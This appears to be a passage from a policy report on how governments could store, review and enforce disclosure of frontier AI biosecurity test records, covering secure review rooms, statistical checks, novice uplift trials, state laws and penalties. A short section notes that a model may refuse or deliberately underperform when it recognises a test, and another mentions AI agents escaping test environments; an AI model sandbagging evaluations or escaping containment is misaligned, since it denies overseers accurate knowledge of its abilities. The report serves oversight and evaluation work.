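Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but the forum found too little agreement to recommend this. As a compromise, it proposes that developers publish general principles, such as the use of tools or the number of hours testers spent improving the model's performance.

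The forum suggests sharing details of a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. A set time makes sense for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can correct it. It makes much less sense for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall those copies and people may still be able to exploit the weakness years later.

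Test results can also change which tier material belongs in. If a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want it to publish more than usual so that outsiders can test the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the forum accepts that the developer may publish little beyond the overall risk level. This is reasonable for safety, but it means the public learns least about the most worrying models. Officials' access matters most for those models, partly because officials can check whether the withheld details are dangerous.

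Sorting the record item by item can miss answers that are harmless individually but could help an attacker when combined. Someone with biological expertise should therefore review the government copy as a whole before it leaves the developer.

### Working in a secure room

A secure room could hold a computer with no network connection and no way to copy files. Reviewers would leave their phones outside, and a security officer would check their notes before they left. Most of the rules would be covered by the Five Safes, a set of principles for access to sensitive data. Melissa Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends them for research computing. The principles are that the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs should all be safe. The outputs in this case would be the notes and conclusions that reviewers take away.

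The arrangement is slow, so the third tier should stay small. Suppose 30 of Heron 3's 300 questions were dangerous. Ten runs would produce 300 answers to them. If each answer reached the limit of 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 1.1 million words, which one official reading 250 words a minute could finish in 75 hours, or two working weeks. If the developer put all 3,000 answers in the room, reading them would take 20 weeks, and the official would probably skim or give up.

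### Attestation by an outside body

STREAM has the developer show sensitive details to an independent body, without giving the public or a regulator a copy. That body then writes a statement for the model report about what it saw. McCaslin and colleagues do not mark a report down for an omission that such a statement covers.

They also show that a redacted example can still be informative. Their sample question removes the pathogen, the change made to it and the steps of the answer, but keeps the structure of the task, the approximate length of each missing passage and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. A reader learns that the model had to write a long technical procedure, but not how to carry it out.

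An attestation's value depends on how detailed it is. A statement that "an independent expert reviewed our tests" is nearly worthless. A useful statement about Heron 3 would say that two named reviewers read all 300 questions and 100 of the answers, that the questions matched the company's description, that the reviewers disagreed with the marking of four answers, and that they did not see the abandoned runs. It would also say who paid the reviewers.

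Unlike disclosure, attestation creates no new store of dangerous material, and it still gives the public something to rely on. But the reviewers see only what the developer shows them, and under a voluntary arrangement they can't insist on seeing a missing file. If the reviewers make a mistake, nobody else can reanalyse the data. A law could combine the two approaches by giving a government office the right to inspect the full record in a secure room and requiring it to publish a statement of what it found. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security would also give some experts outside government secure access to the complete details, so that they could criticise officials' judgement.

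### One archive or several

A single government archive would let officials compare companies without travelling, but would also be an obvious target for spies and thieves. Leaving the dangerous files with developers avoids creating that target, but each company would control the room and computer used for any inspection, and perhaps its timing.

Suppose each store of test records has a 1% chance of a serious leak each year. Over ten years, the chance that a particular developer's record leaks is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If the government also holds a full copy, the record can leak from either store, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Because a retention duty requires the developer to keep its copy, a central archive adds to the developer's leak risk instead of replacing it.

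The 1% figure is invented, and a government vault might well be safer than a company's servers. But a single breach of the vault could expose all five records. How much worse that would be depends on how much the records overlap. If every company tests the same critical steps, a thief who stole one company's record would already have most of what is in the others.

People with authorized access can also leak dangerous details. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a group of scientists who have accidentally made a dangerous virus. Most think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the virus at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The more people who can release something, the more likely it is that one of them will sincerely believe they should. This is a reason to limit the number of readers as well as the number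 of copies.

The best compromise seems to be letting developers keep the dangerous third-tier files and putting the rest in a government archive. Officials would hold an index of the third-tier files and their hashes, so they would know what exists and could detect changes. The law would also need a plan for developers that close or are sold, such as moving their files to a government vault before anyone wipes the servers.

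### Classification and its legal limits

Classification could protect the most dangerous material with secure buildings, vetted staff and criminal penalties, but it is doubtful that the government can legally classify a private company's biology tests. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it. A company's test of its own model, done without government money or secret intelligence, does not obviously meet any of those conditions.

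Officials could classify their own analysis of the record, because the government would have produced it. It is less clear whether receiving a copy would let them classify the company's original, so a disclosure law should specify this. The Atomic Energy Act restricts some information about nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, and the government has argued that this covers private work. Biology has no equivalent law, and a ban on publishing privately produced research would face a First Amendment challenge.

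Export controls can cover some private technical information, and the Dutch government tried to apply them to Fouchier's flu research. Lewis and colleagues note that critics consider export controls and classification inappropriate for the biological sciences. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. That policy excludes proprietary research, so it would probably not protect an unpublished company test, but it shows how reluctant the government has been to make biological research secret.

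Classification also shuts out people whose help officials need. Many academic virologists have no security clearance, and foreign experts can rarely get an American one. Secrecy may also alarm other countries. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warns that they could mistake US government tests involving harmful biological agents for work on weapons, and a classified programme would be harder to explain.

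A system lighter than classification could protect most third-tier material. People who work with the most dangerous pathogens in US laboratories already go through an FBI security risk assessment, which is a background check rather than a full security clearance. Congress could create a protected category for biosecurity test records, require a similar check for anyone who enters the secure room, and punish deliberate leaks. Officials could then classify only tests that reveal secret intelligence, such as what a particular group is trying to build.

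## How a government reviewer would check the record

No government appears to have published a procedure for reviewing a biosecurity test record. A sensible procedure would start with quick checks, such as whether the record covers the right model, before the reviewer spends time recalculating scores. The STREAM checklist covers many of the same points, but McCaslin and colleagues designed it to judge how clearly a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could therefore meet every criterion while reporting an uninformative test.

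### Files and model versions

The reviewer first checks that the record is complete by comparing the files with the tests the developer promised in its safety framework, the runs in the software log and any tests outside evaluators say they ran. The most common fault is probably a missing run, which the run numbers and computer logs described earlier would reveal. This check requires no knowledge of biology and might take an afternoon.

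Next, the reviewer checks whether the tested model is the same as the released one. Developers may keep training a model or adjusting its safeguards until shortly before release, so they can test a version that no customer uses. The reviewer compares the hashes of the two sets of weights to see whether they are identical, and reads the settings files to see which filters and tools were active for each model.

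A reviewer may have to match the test records to two versions of the model. Capability tests should use a version with few or no safeguards, while safeguard tests mean little unless they use the settings that customers will get. If the weights changed after the main tests, the developer should have repeated at least some of those tests on the final version.

### Whether the test could have found the danger

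A biologist should then compare the developer's threat scenario with a random sample of the questions. Tests often measure factual recall when the worry is practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious mismatch. Experts write many benchmark questions in technical language, yet people often treat the scores as a measure of how much a model would help novices. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

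A reviewer can tell from the wording of the questions whether a test shows what a beginner could learn from the model. A pastry chef might ask the invented model Heron 3 about "insufficient gluten development", while a beginner would type "why is my bread flat?" A high score on the chef's version shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that the beginner would get it.

The reviewer would next check whether the test elicited the model's full ability. A model can score badly because of a poor prompt, a missing tool or a tight length limit, and the reviewer can find the resulting refusals, failed tool calls and unfinished answers in the transcripts. Suppose a model scores 52% on 100 questions, against a threshold of 55%, and 12 of its wrong answers were cut off at the length limit. If it would have got half of those right with a higher limit, it would have scored 58%.

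To check the grading, the reviewer has someone mark a random sample of answers again without seeing the original marks. Disagreements that mostly go in one direction suggest a faulty answer key or grader. In Heron 3's record, three pastry chefs agreed with the automated grader on 282 of 300 answers, or 94%. But if the grader had wrongly failed the model on all 18 disputed answers, and the sample was representative, the corrected average would rise from 57.2% to about 63%, above the company's threshold of 60%. If the errors were split evenly between wrong passes and wrong fails, the average would not change.

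### Recalculating the result

The reviewer now recalculates the score from the individual marks and works out its uncertainty. For 52 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.05

and the approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.52 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or about 42% to 62%.

If testers drew many sets of 100 questions from the same large pool, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the model's true score. The 55% threshold lies well inside this interval. A developer that reported only "52%, below our threshold" would be correct about the arithmetic, but the result could not rule out a true score of 55% or more. A model whose true score was exactly 55% would get 52 or fewer right about three times in ten.

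More questions would narrow the interval, but with the same score of 52%, the developer would need roughly 1,070 to bring the top of the interval below 55%. It would need far fewer if the model scored 30%, so a small test can be enough when the score is not close to the threshold.

A common mistake is to count repeated runs as new questions. Heron 3 answered 300 questions ten times each. Treating these as 3,000 independent answers gives an interval of about 55.4% to 59.0%, which appears to rule out the 60% threshold. The company's record gives an interval of 52.0% to 62.4%, which includes the threshold. Repeating a run reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but the test still contains only 300 questions. The reviewer can spot this mistake in the analysis code or by noticing that the interval looks too narrow.

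A cautious regulator could require developers to treat a threshold as crossed unless the test result's whole uncertainty interval falls below it. Small, imprecise tests would count against developers, giving them a reason to run larger ones. Some harmless models would get unnecessary safeguards, so the rule makes most sense where missing a dangerous model would be much worse than restricting a safe one.

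### Repeating a sample and judging the conclusion

The reviewer then reruns part of the test. A score that nobody can reproduce may depend on a setting the developer forgot to record. But scores also vary by chance, even when the settings are the same. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, its scores on two runs will differ by ten points or more about one time in six. The reviewer should therefore look for large gaps and then compare the transcripts from both runs to find the cause.

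If a model does much better on a developer's test than on new questions of similar difficulty, it may have seen the test questions in training. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a government effort to build a test from questions that models have not seen. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with CAISI on 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, and kept them private so that models could not learn them. Roughly 30 frontier models took the test. Their accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. The models often answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question.

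Finally, the reviewer decides whether the developer's conclusion follows from the evidence. A common error is to turn "we found no clear effect" into "there is no effect". The reviewer compares the final wording with the confidence interval, the threshold the developer set in advance, and any dissent. If a team wrote in January that a score above 50% would lead to a human trial, then called a score of 52% reassuring in February, the reviewer will see the change in the dated memos.

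### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work, and it is a good test of that last step. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

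The participants got goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and choose materials from a list. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed it, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The AI group did slightly worse than the internet group, but it would have done better if two more of its members had succeeded. Its success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

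The trial was too small for such a difficult task. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

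To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) of 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. Under the same model, they estimated an 85.5% chance that AI provides any benefit.

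The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the outcome they registered in advance, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar overall estimates. Some of the detailed results also suggest a benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it came from a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit. A two-sided test would roughly double it.

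So the trial does not show that these models gave novices a large advantage or that they gave none. It is some evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase. Whether an increase of 1.4 times would be acceptable cannot be determined statistically, and a developer should decide that before running a trial.

A reviewer would also find several changes in this record. On the second day, the researchers relaxed the rule for moving on from the first task. After the participants had finished, they lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure. A reviewer can tell from the dates that they did this before unblinding the data, so they could not have picked a figure that favoured one group. They assigned people to groups using public random numbers from NIST at times they had registered in advance, so an outsider can check that nobody manipulated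 the assignment.

The available AI models also changed during the trial, as participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The usage logs would show how much each participant had used each model, but the final percentages cannot separate the models' effects.

The trial cannot establish how much risk later models pose. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, six months after the last session, and they caution against using it to estimate "worst-case frontier risk". The models in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. More accurate models, better-trained users or software that carries out some of the steps could change the result. On the other hand, participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, so even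 the few who succeeded did not show that they could complete a whole project alone.

### Novices working on computers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from the same period. The study gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI did better on seven of the eight. On SecureBio's virology test, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for people with only the internet and 22.2% for experts.

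The two studies are consistent. A written answer may depend on finding the right fact and reasoning about it, while laboratory work also depends on handling cells and noticing when something looks wrong. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

The study's headline figure, the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy mentioned earlier, is an odds ratio, so a reviewer who calculated the ratio of accuracies instead would get a smaller number. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large effect, at about three and a half times the original accuracy. The odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, rose from about 1/19 to about 1/5.

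The summary and the main text also describe one figure differently. According to the summary, 89.6% of the AI users reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but in the main text, 89.6% is the share who gave no indication of difficulty. Some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it. A reviewer could check the stored responses and conversations to see how often a model had refused.

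AI users had an advantage on every set of problems in the study except a long virology design task, which also had the most obvious flaws. The internet group averaged 58.2% on that task and the AI group 53.4%. The researchers gave everyone the published paper that explained the method, which reduced what AI could add, and accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. A few participants also found questions from two public tests online. Zhang and colleagues disclose all of these problems, but a reader could not learn about them from the scores alone.

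The number of participants is also less reassuring than it looks. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice tests, while the other 47 typically did one coding task each. Hundreds of answers from ten people give much less information about novices in general than the same number from hundreds of people.

The models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI averaged 25.3%. A trial with inexperienced users can therefore understate how much the same model would help someone who used it better.

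### What the record cannot show

The record contains only the tests that someone ran. A developer that expected a bad result could skip the test, and its files would still be complete and accurate. A reviewer can partly make up for this by asking why a company left out a test that its competitors use, which is easier for an office that sees several companies' records. But there may be dangers that no company tests for because nobody has thought of them yet.

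Records also cannot reveal an ability that no tester managed to bring out. To look for such an ability, the reviewer needs access to the model, or at least a result from an outside team that worked on the prompts independently.

A model may also refuse more often, or deliberately underperform, when it recognises a test. The transcripts sometimes contain signs of this, such as a remark that the question looks like an exam, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators can compare how it behaves on obvious tests and on tasks that look like ordinary use. Similar scores on both would be somewhat reassuring, but would not prove that the model mistook the second group for ordinary use.

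### The offices that might do this work

Reviewing the files would take a modest staff. If five developers each released four models a year, with ten benchmarks per model and five days of review per benchmark, the work would take 1,000 working days a year, or four to five full-time people. Uplift trials and expert red-teaming would take longer to review. It would be harder to find people who understand biology, statistics and AI testing, and to keep them when developers can offer much higher pay.

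CAISI (renamed CAISSI) has the most relevant experience in the United States, but it gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

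The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press, which wrote the ABC story, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report in October that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that politicians might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, and political interference would be easier to spot if the centre resumed publishing its methods and findings.

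Outside experts could fill some of the gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's classified assessments of AI models. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The proposal concerns cyber capabilities and picks centres with experience in AI and cybersecurity. For biology, the government could turn to the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center in Maryland, which is also a federally funded research centre and already works with dangerous pathogens.

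The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers. It can demand a developer's documents, and under Article 92 of the AI Act it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers cover most of the procedure described here, including the repeated sample. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but they include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and it is unclear how many could judge a virology test. The office also has many other duties. That year it sought contractors to help assess risks including chemical and biological ones, so it evidently did not expect to do all the assessment itself.

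New York has only begun to staff DIGIT, the office that will oversee the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September: Marc Gilman, formerly the chief lawyer at a compliance software company. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the Act, but has not said how many people the office will eventually have. Technology and cybersecurity specialists from the Department of Financial Services are helping in the meantime.

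On 10 November Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with about 80 researchers from around the state. It has $55 million in donations and state money, and will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. The researchers can use Empire AI, a $500 million computing partnership, so they should be able to run large tests.

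The centre's expertise in biology is less clear. Its interim directors, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, are prominent computer scientists, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). When Morrisett described the centre's work to CBS News, he talked about stopping AI agents from escaping their test environments and defending against new kinds of attack. Some of the 80 researchers may well be biologists, but the state would need to assign them to these reviews.

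Lack of access is a bigger obstacle. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It could test a released model with its own questions, but it could not check a developer's record for missing runs or regrade the answers in it. DIGIT could do little more, because the amended RAISE Act entitles it to summaries, not test records.

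California has similar gaps. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. One of the guide's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential summaries.

### What a finding could lead to

The reviewer should respond to most findings by first asking the developer about them. A missing run may have an innocent explanation, and the developer can often supply the file or correct a calculation within days. The reviewer should ask in writing and set a deadline, so that the question and the answer become part of the record.

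If the answer does not settle the matter, the next step is usually another test. The 52% score should be followed up with more questions, and a test on the wrong version should be rerun on the right one. Both might take a few days. A new laboratory trial would take much longer. The one by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to reach publication, so an agency with 30 days to review a model could not wait for one. It could ask for temporary safeguards while the trial went ahead, or accept that the result would arrive after release.

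If a model may have crossed a threshold, its safeguards should be strengthened. The developer could block more biology requests, limit some abilities to approved scientists or delay a risky tool such as web search. Under its voluntary agreements, CAISI can only recommend such changes. The EU can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. The FRONTIER Act would give the US Commerce Secretary a narrower power to suspend a model in an emergency.

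A reviewer who cannot deal with a finding alone should refer it to another authority. If the files suggest that a company hid bad results, an enforcement agency should investigate. DIGIT may pass companies' quarterly risk assessments to other government bodies, and National Law Review reports that on 17 November New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. If a transcript from real use suggests that someone is planning an attack, the reviewer should tell the police at once, without waiting to finish checking the statistics.

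A review could also show that a developer has been too cautious. For example, if a grader had marked wrong answers as right, the developer might have added strict safeguards that the model did not need, and the model would be refusing requests from legitimate scientists as a result. The reviewer should be as willing to report that error as one that made the model look safer than it was.

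## Enforcing the duty without discouraging tests

If a law covers only the tests a developer has already run, the developer can reduce its exposure by testing less. It can also choose an uninformative test, make little effort to elicit the model's capabilities, or discuss a worrying result without writing it down. None of this would break the law, and the developer would end up knowing less about its model.

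For decades, American chemical law gave companies a reason not to test. The Toxic Substances Control Act required them to submit the safety data they already had on a new chemical, but not to produce any. The EPA could order tests, but it usually needed evidence of a possible danger first, which was hard to get without tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data. Fear of disclosure does not fully explain why the figure was so low, because some tests would have cost more than a minor chemical was worth. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests.

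### An example with invented costs

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's new model has a serious biological capability nobody has noticed. A thorough test costs $2 million and would certainly find it. A weak test costs $500,000 and would find it one time in four. If officials learn of the capability, delays and extra safeguards cost the company $50 million. If the company releases the model without dealing with the capability, it can expect to lose $10 million through lawsuits and departing customers.

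The expected cost of testing thoroughly and disclosing the result is

$2 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $12 million

and the expected cost of not testing is

0.2 × $10 million = $2 million.

The company therefore saves $10 million by not testing. The public could lose far more, since the company would pay for only a small part of the damage from a biological attack.

The table adds two more choices and three changes to the law. It assumes that officials detect half of all violations and that a company they catch pays only the fine. Costs are in millions of dollars.

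| The company's choice | Disclose existing results only | Add duties to test and keep records, with a $1 million fine | Same duties, $50 million fine | $50 million fine and protection for prompt reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test thoroughly and disclose | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Test thoroughly, delete a bad result | 4.0 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Run a weak test | 4.5 | 5.0 | 29.5 | 28.0 |
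| Run no test | 2.0 | 2.5 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

With a $1 million fine, not testing is still the cheapest choice. A $50 million fine makes not testing very expensive, but deleting a bad result still costs the company less than disclosing it, because the company risks the fine only in the 20% of cases where it has something to delete. Honest testing is the cheapest choice only in the last column, where the law gives a company that reports promptly time to add safeguards, which cuts the cost of a bad result from $50 million to $20 million.

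Companies also test because their staff want to know whether a model is dangerous, a motive the table leaves out. Whatever the numbers, a fine deters a violation only if it exceeds the company's gain from the violation divided by the chance of detection. For skipping the test, that is $10 million / 0.5, or $20 million.

### A minimum duty to test

A law that only required developers to "test for biological risk" would do little, because one easy benchmark would satisfy it. A useful minimum standard would specify the kinds of test and require a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities, with enough questions to distinguish its score from the threshold. It could also require a trial with human participants when a model comes close to the threshold.

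The state laws instead leave these choices to each developer's own framework. Under the New York State Senate text of the amended RAISE Act, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its framework, so a company that promises five tests takes on more legal risk than one that promises a single test.

The FRONTIER Act could narrow this gap. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the new Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. These could include a list of biosecurity tests, although the summary does not mention one.

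### Protection for honest reporting

California, New York and Illinois all have a good-faith exception for false statements. It helps a company that honestly misjudges a risk, but not one that discovers a danger and reports it.

Aviation regulators offer a more useful kind of protection. Under a long-running US programme, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

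The EPA tried something similar with chemicals in 1991, when it offered to cap penalties for companies that handed over studies they should have reported earlier. Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies. This suggests that capping penalties can get companies to disclose records they withheld under the threat of fines alone.

Protecting developers from liability can go too far. SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. A company that ran poor tests might therefore keep its protection as long as it had published the right documents. A safer rule would reduce regulatory penalties for companies that report promptly and completely, while leaving injured people free to sue.

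### What the penalties cover

The table compares maximum penalties. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and its entries describe the version introduced in July 2026.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Does it apply to a missing test record? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Not expressly |
| New York RAISE Act as amended | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Not expressly |
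| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Not expressly, though it applies to a missing audit |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the record is part of the required documentation |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order | Probably, for material behind a verifier's assessment |

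Amendments cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. New York's was also greatly reduced, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million.

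The list of punishable violations matters as much as the size of the penalty. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) lists four: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own framework. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* contains the same four. Neither list includes failing to keep redacted information for five years, even though keeping it is the only express retention duty in either law. An attorney general could argue that a redacted document is not "compliant" if the developer did not keep the original, but a court might disagree. The penalties also apply only to large developers.

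New York's original Act was stronger on this point. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes its requirement that developers keep enough detail for their tests to be replicated. A developer that failed to do so could apparently have faced the $10 million penalty.

Besides imposing fines, a disclosure law could deter deletion by presuming, when a biosecurity record is missing, that the model crossed the capability threshold. The presumption would last until the company repeated the test. Similarly, when a party to a federal lawsuit destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable. In the invented example, a company caught deleting its bad result would then face the $50 million in delays and safeguards it had tried to avoid. The law would need an exception for accidents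 such as a server fire, provided the company reported the loss quickly.

### Audits in Illinois and California

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The duty to adopt a safety framework also begins in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

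The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an earlier version than the one the governor signed, would let the auditor see all the material it reasonably needed, including unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would report any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls.

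An auditor with this access could discover that a developer never ran a test it had promised. But the audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer that promised one easy benchmark and ran it could pass.

The audit might not preserve much evidence either. That version of the bill would let a developer stop the auditor from copying material or taking notes. The developer would have to keep the audit report while a frontier model was deployed and for five years afterward, the same period New York once required for test details. If the developer deleted the tests after the audit, the report might be the only record left.

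California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. The final text of the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising independent verification organisations. The office of Sen. McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary. A developer may still want an audit because one that follows a standard identified under the law will be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from its model.

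The second law requires the agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI rules, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can remove an auditor for violations and refer the case to the attorney general. Illinois' audits begin a year before this register must open, so the first auditors there may not have been through any such screening.

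Legislators weakened one of the second law's auditor independence rules before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The digest of the final law describes a ban on seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company afterward therefore has a reason to be lenient.

Overseeing auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

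### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who knows that a team deleted a run. In the invented example, if whistleblowers raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90%, the expected cost of deleting a bad result under a $50 million fine would rise from $9 million to $13 million. Disclosing the result would then cost slightly less than deleting it, even without protection for prompt reporting.

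California bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that these employees can sue but can obtain only court orders and legal fees. An employee who lost a year's salary would have to recover it under another law. The legislature also removed protection for contractors, although outside experts and graders often see the most sensitive biological tests.

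The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general law. The earlier Illinois text protects employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. It would also require large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

A retention duty would strengthen all these protections. Today, deleting an embarrassing test run may not violate any AI law, so an employee who reports it might have to show that the deletion created a serious public danger. If the law required developers to keep every run, the deletion would itself be a violation that the employee could report.

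### Emergency orders

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would deal with dangerous models, not missing paperwork. But they would affect whether a company tests, because a bad result could lead Commerce to suspend its model.

The bill limits that risk for developers. Trahan's office explains that Commerce would have to give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to federal court in Washington. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive a copy of every order, and wilful violations would be crimes.

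The chance to fix the problem gives companies a reason to find it early. Congress could strengthen that reason by requiring the Secretary to consider whether the company reported the result promptly and has already added safeguards. The Secretary should still be able to act if those safeguards aren't enough.

### Disputes so far

Most of the public disputes in 2025 concerned voluntary promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Google replied that it was meeting them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card the following month.

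None of these broke the law at the time, but they show where disputes are likely to arise under the new laws. A developer might call its release experimental or argue that the model is not new enough to need a report.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI said its framework required them only when such a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the claim, which was about cybersecurity, not biology.

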